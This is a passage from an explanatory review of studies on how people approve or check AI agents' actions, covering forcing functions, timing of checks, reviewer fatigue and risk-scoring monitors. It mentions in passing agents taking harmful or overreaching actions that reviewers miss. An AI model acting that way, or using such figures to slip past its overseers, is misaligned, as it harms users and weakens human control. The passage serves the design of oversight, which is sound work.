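Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt a quick answer and require some thought. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked for it, some had to decide before they saw it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

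When the AI was wrong, people with these designs chose the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People with no AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing people to think recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

The three designs did not differ significantly, but a simple delay may work less well on a permission prompt. In the study, the delay came before the suggestion, so people had 30 seconds to form their own answer. Most delays on a permission prompt would come after the command appears, when the person could just wait for the button to work.

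Writing a reason is harder to do without thinking. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students in a data science course eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal they had written. Four were sound and four contained a planted flaw, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. The researchers randomly assigned students either to accept or reject each suggestion or to do the same and write a short reason every time. The main comparison covered 129 students:

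| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

In the terms used for agents, the catch rate rose from 35% to 59%, with no increase in the false refusal rate. A comparison group who could accept all eight suggestions at once did so 32% of the time, about as often as students who had to click on each one separately accepted all eight. The extra clicks seem to have made little difference here, as with the copied Firefox warning in Chrome.

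Students often gave little justification for their decisions. Those who accepted flawed suggestions wrote reasons such as "it's reasonable", and some who rejected them wrote "Not really necessary" every time. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. More often they objected that it didn't fit their argument, so they might have accepted a fabrication that supported their side.

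Having to write something may have helped because it took longer or because it hinted that some suggestions were bad, and Tao and colleagues can't separate these explanations from the effect of reasoning. They argue that a hint alone would probably have made students reject more of the good suggestions too, which didn't happen. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds when they had to write reasons and 121 seconds when they didn't, or roughly 37 and 15 seconds per decision. Few developers would tolerate spending 37 seconds on every shell command.

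Half of the suggestions were flawed, and the students were revising their own work on a familiar topic. A user who approves an agent's database command may see flawed proposals less often and know less about the material. The students also did the exercise only once, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last. Someone who has to explain 50 approvals a day could soon start reusing a stock phrase.

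Other attempts to make people think have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would change if a key step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither.

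People who were asked about the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They did significantly better than those who were asked "what if" questions, but not clearly better than those who were asked nothing. The paper's adjusted analysis associates the assumptions questions with less accurate feedback than no questions, while its raw figures show the opposite. The experiment is therefore weak support for adding them. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design by how useful people find it.

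*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce how much biased AI recommendations influenced decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. These people may also be the most likely to approve an agent's actions by reflex.

Users can also put their effort into getting past the friction instead of into the decision. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people six deliberately awkward chatbots for short writing tasks. One rejected requests of fewer than 20 words, and another showed its answer only while the user held down four keys. All six increased workload and took longer than an ordinary chatbot, and on average they took longer than writing without AI. One participant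 met the word limit by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier answers. If a permission prompt required a written reason, users would be tempted to try the same tricks unless somebody read the answers.

Software can check a person's prediction more easily than their reason for approving an action. *Stop Pressing 1*, which Sabri presented at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, proposes that people type in plain language what they expect the agent to do before they approve the action. The test harness then compares the prediction with what the agent does. This is similar to having a clinician retype a patient's details, where a mismatch can reveal that the wrong record is open.

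Sabri's abstract describes a study comparing this design with an ordinary confirmation and with questions written by the agent, but gives no results. Sabri plans to count both the planted misbehavior that people catch and the clean requests they wrongly flag. In practice, a person who can't follow a command can't predict its effect either. The software would also need a reliable way to decide whether a prediction such as "it will tidy up the old files" matches a command that deletes a folder.

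### Choosing when to ask during a long task

An agent can ask for confirmation after every step, only at the end, or at selected points. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model that chooses those points to minimize a task's expected completion time. They based it on observations of eight people supervising agents. The participants typically looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there.

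The researchers' simulated shopping task shows why the timing of checks matters. The agent needed 20 seconds for each of eight steps and had an 87.5% chance of getting each one right, so it had a 34% chance of completing all eight correctly. If it made a mistake in the first step and the user checked only at the end, the agent had to redo all eight steps, which took 160 seconds. With a check after the second step, it had to redo only two, which took 40 seconds. But if the mistake came in the last step, the early check only added work.

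The model weighs these possibilities. If the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = c + P × R(j) + Σ q(m) × [D(m) + F + W(m, j) + R(m − 1)]

Here c is the time the check takes, P is the probability that every step since i was correct, and R(x) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step x. The sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j, and q(m) is the probability that the first mistake is at step m. D(m) is the time to find the mistake, F is the time to explain the correction, and W(m, j) is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j. The software works backwards from the last step to calculate the best next check for every possible starting point.

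In the test, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average when people checked at the points the model chose, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds when they checked only at the end. The intermediate checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

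This is good evidence that well-timed checks save time when agents often fail. In the study, six of each participant's seven tasks contained a mistake. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks, and the model would schedule fewer.

But the model minimizes time rather than harm, so it can skip a check that matters. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the wrong account for a $10,000 payment, redoing the step takes 20 seconds, and checking it takes ten. The check would save an average of only 0.02 seconds of rework, so a model that counts only time would omit it. If a wrong payment can't be recovered, however, the check prevents an average loss of up to $10, which is well worth ten seconds.

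The model's checks also come after the agent has carried out the steps. The user can still correct a shopping cart at that point, but it is too late to stop an email that has been sent. The model also assumes that users recognize a mistake whenever they check, yet in 5 of the 40 runs the researchers watched while developing it, people failed to identify an error. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that time is the only cost in their model. They suggest adding money and risk, and studying compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent appears.

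### Asking about fewer actions

If reviewers tire, a prompt about a harmless action uses up attention that they may need for a harmful one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions a coding agent might take. A language model gave most of them a risk score, and simple rules scored the clear cases. The software ran actions below a chosen score automatically and sent the rest to an imaginary reviewer. Turan assumed that the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

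r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of prompts already answered and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C set to 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 prompts, half of the dangerous actions after 50, and a fifth from 65 onwards.

| Prompts before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
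|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three levels, asking the reviewer about every action was less safe than asking selectively. Selective prompting let some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer caught enough of the others to make up for it.

The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan says. If the imaginary reviewer never tired, they would catch every harmful action they saw, and asking about everything would be safest. Nobody fitted the curve to data from real people, and it leaves out recovery after a break. It also assumes the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Their catch rate was lower later in the session, which fits a decline but not this particular curve.

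The best shares of 64% to 72% also don't show how often an agent should ask for approval in ordinary work, because Turan deliberately chose difficult cases and labeled 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as needing approval or a block. An agent whose actions are nearly all harmless should ask about far fewer of them.

The simulated software could only run an action or ask the user about it. An automated reviewer that can also block actions, like Claude Code's, has a safer option than interrupting the user. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts blocked slightly less overreach than people who saw 18, so reducing the number of prompts may not help when there are already few.

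Selective asking also requires someone to decide which actions are risky. Turan had a language model play three imaginary reviewers and label the 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less than these reviewers did, but a single threshold is unlikely to suit everyone.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the same conflict between fatigue and security in existing products. Sandboxes, for example, reduce prompts but protect the user only if they are configured correctly. The survey found one published method, RTBAS, that screened actions by risk and was reported to keep agents useful while strongly protecting against attacks. None of the production systems the survey examined in May 2026 had adopted RTBAS.

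### One harmful action in 1,000 prompts

The prompts that caught the most harmful requests in Hossain's study also took much longer and led to more wrong refusals. Suppose an agent raises 1,000 prompts, one of which is for a harmful action, and reviewers perform exactly as the volunteers did. The total times are rough because they multiply a median.

| Prompt | Review time for 1,000 prompts | Chance of catching the harmful action | Harmless actions refused |
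|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4.5 hours | 45% | 83 |
| Exact details | 6.5 hours | 57% | 100 |
| Full log | 10.7 hours | 68% | 125 |
| Stated consequence | 9.2 hours | 76% | 142 |

Replacing every conventional prompt with one that states the action's consequence would take an extra 4.7 hours and cause about 58 more wrong refusals. If each wrong refusal took up five minutes, as in the earlier example, the change would take about 9.5 hours in total and raise the chance of stopping one harmful action by 31 percentage points. That is worthwhile only if the action would destroy more than about 31 hours of work. Preventing a customer database leak would easily justify the extra time, but preventing the deletion of a test file would not.

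People would have fewer prompts to review if software picked out the actions that need their attention. In Hossain's tests, the monitor either raised an alert or reported missing evidence for 113 of 120 violations and 7 of 120 harmless actions. At those rates, it would send a person about 59 of the 1,000 prompts, including the harmful one 94% of the time.

Answering 59 detailed prompts would take about 33 minutes and lead to roughly eight wrong refusals. The chance of catching the harmful action would be 71%, compared with 45% for 1,000 conventional prompts and 76% for detailed prompts about all 1,000 actions, which would take more than nine hours to read. Even with a much worse monitor, detailed prompts about the selected actions would catch the harmful action at least as often as conventional prompts about every action, as long as the monitor flagged it at least 59% of the time.

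The 71% is probably too high, because it was calculated by multiplying two separate results, on the assumption that people would do as well on the actions the monitor selected. The volunteers also knew they were there to judge requests, and half of the requests were harmful. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers would probably miss a larger share of the harmful actions and refuse fewer harmless ones, as people do when searching for rare targets. They would also be unlikely to spend 16 seconds on each routine prompt.

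Selecting the prompts should help with this too, since reviewers would see about one harmful action in 59 prompts instead of one in 1,000. Harmful actions would still be far rarer than in the study. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future experiments vary the share of harmful requests.
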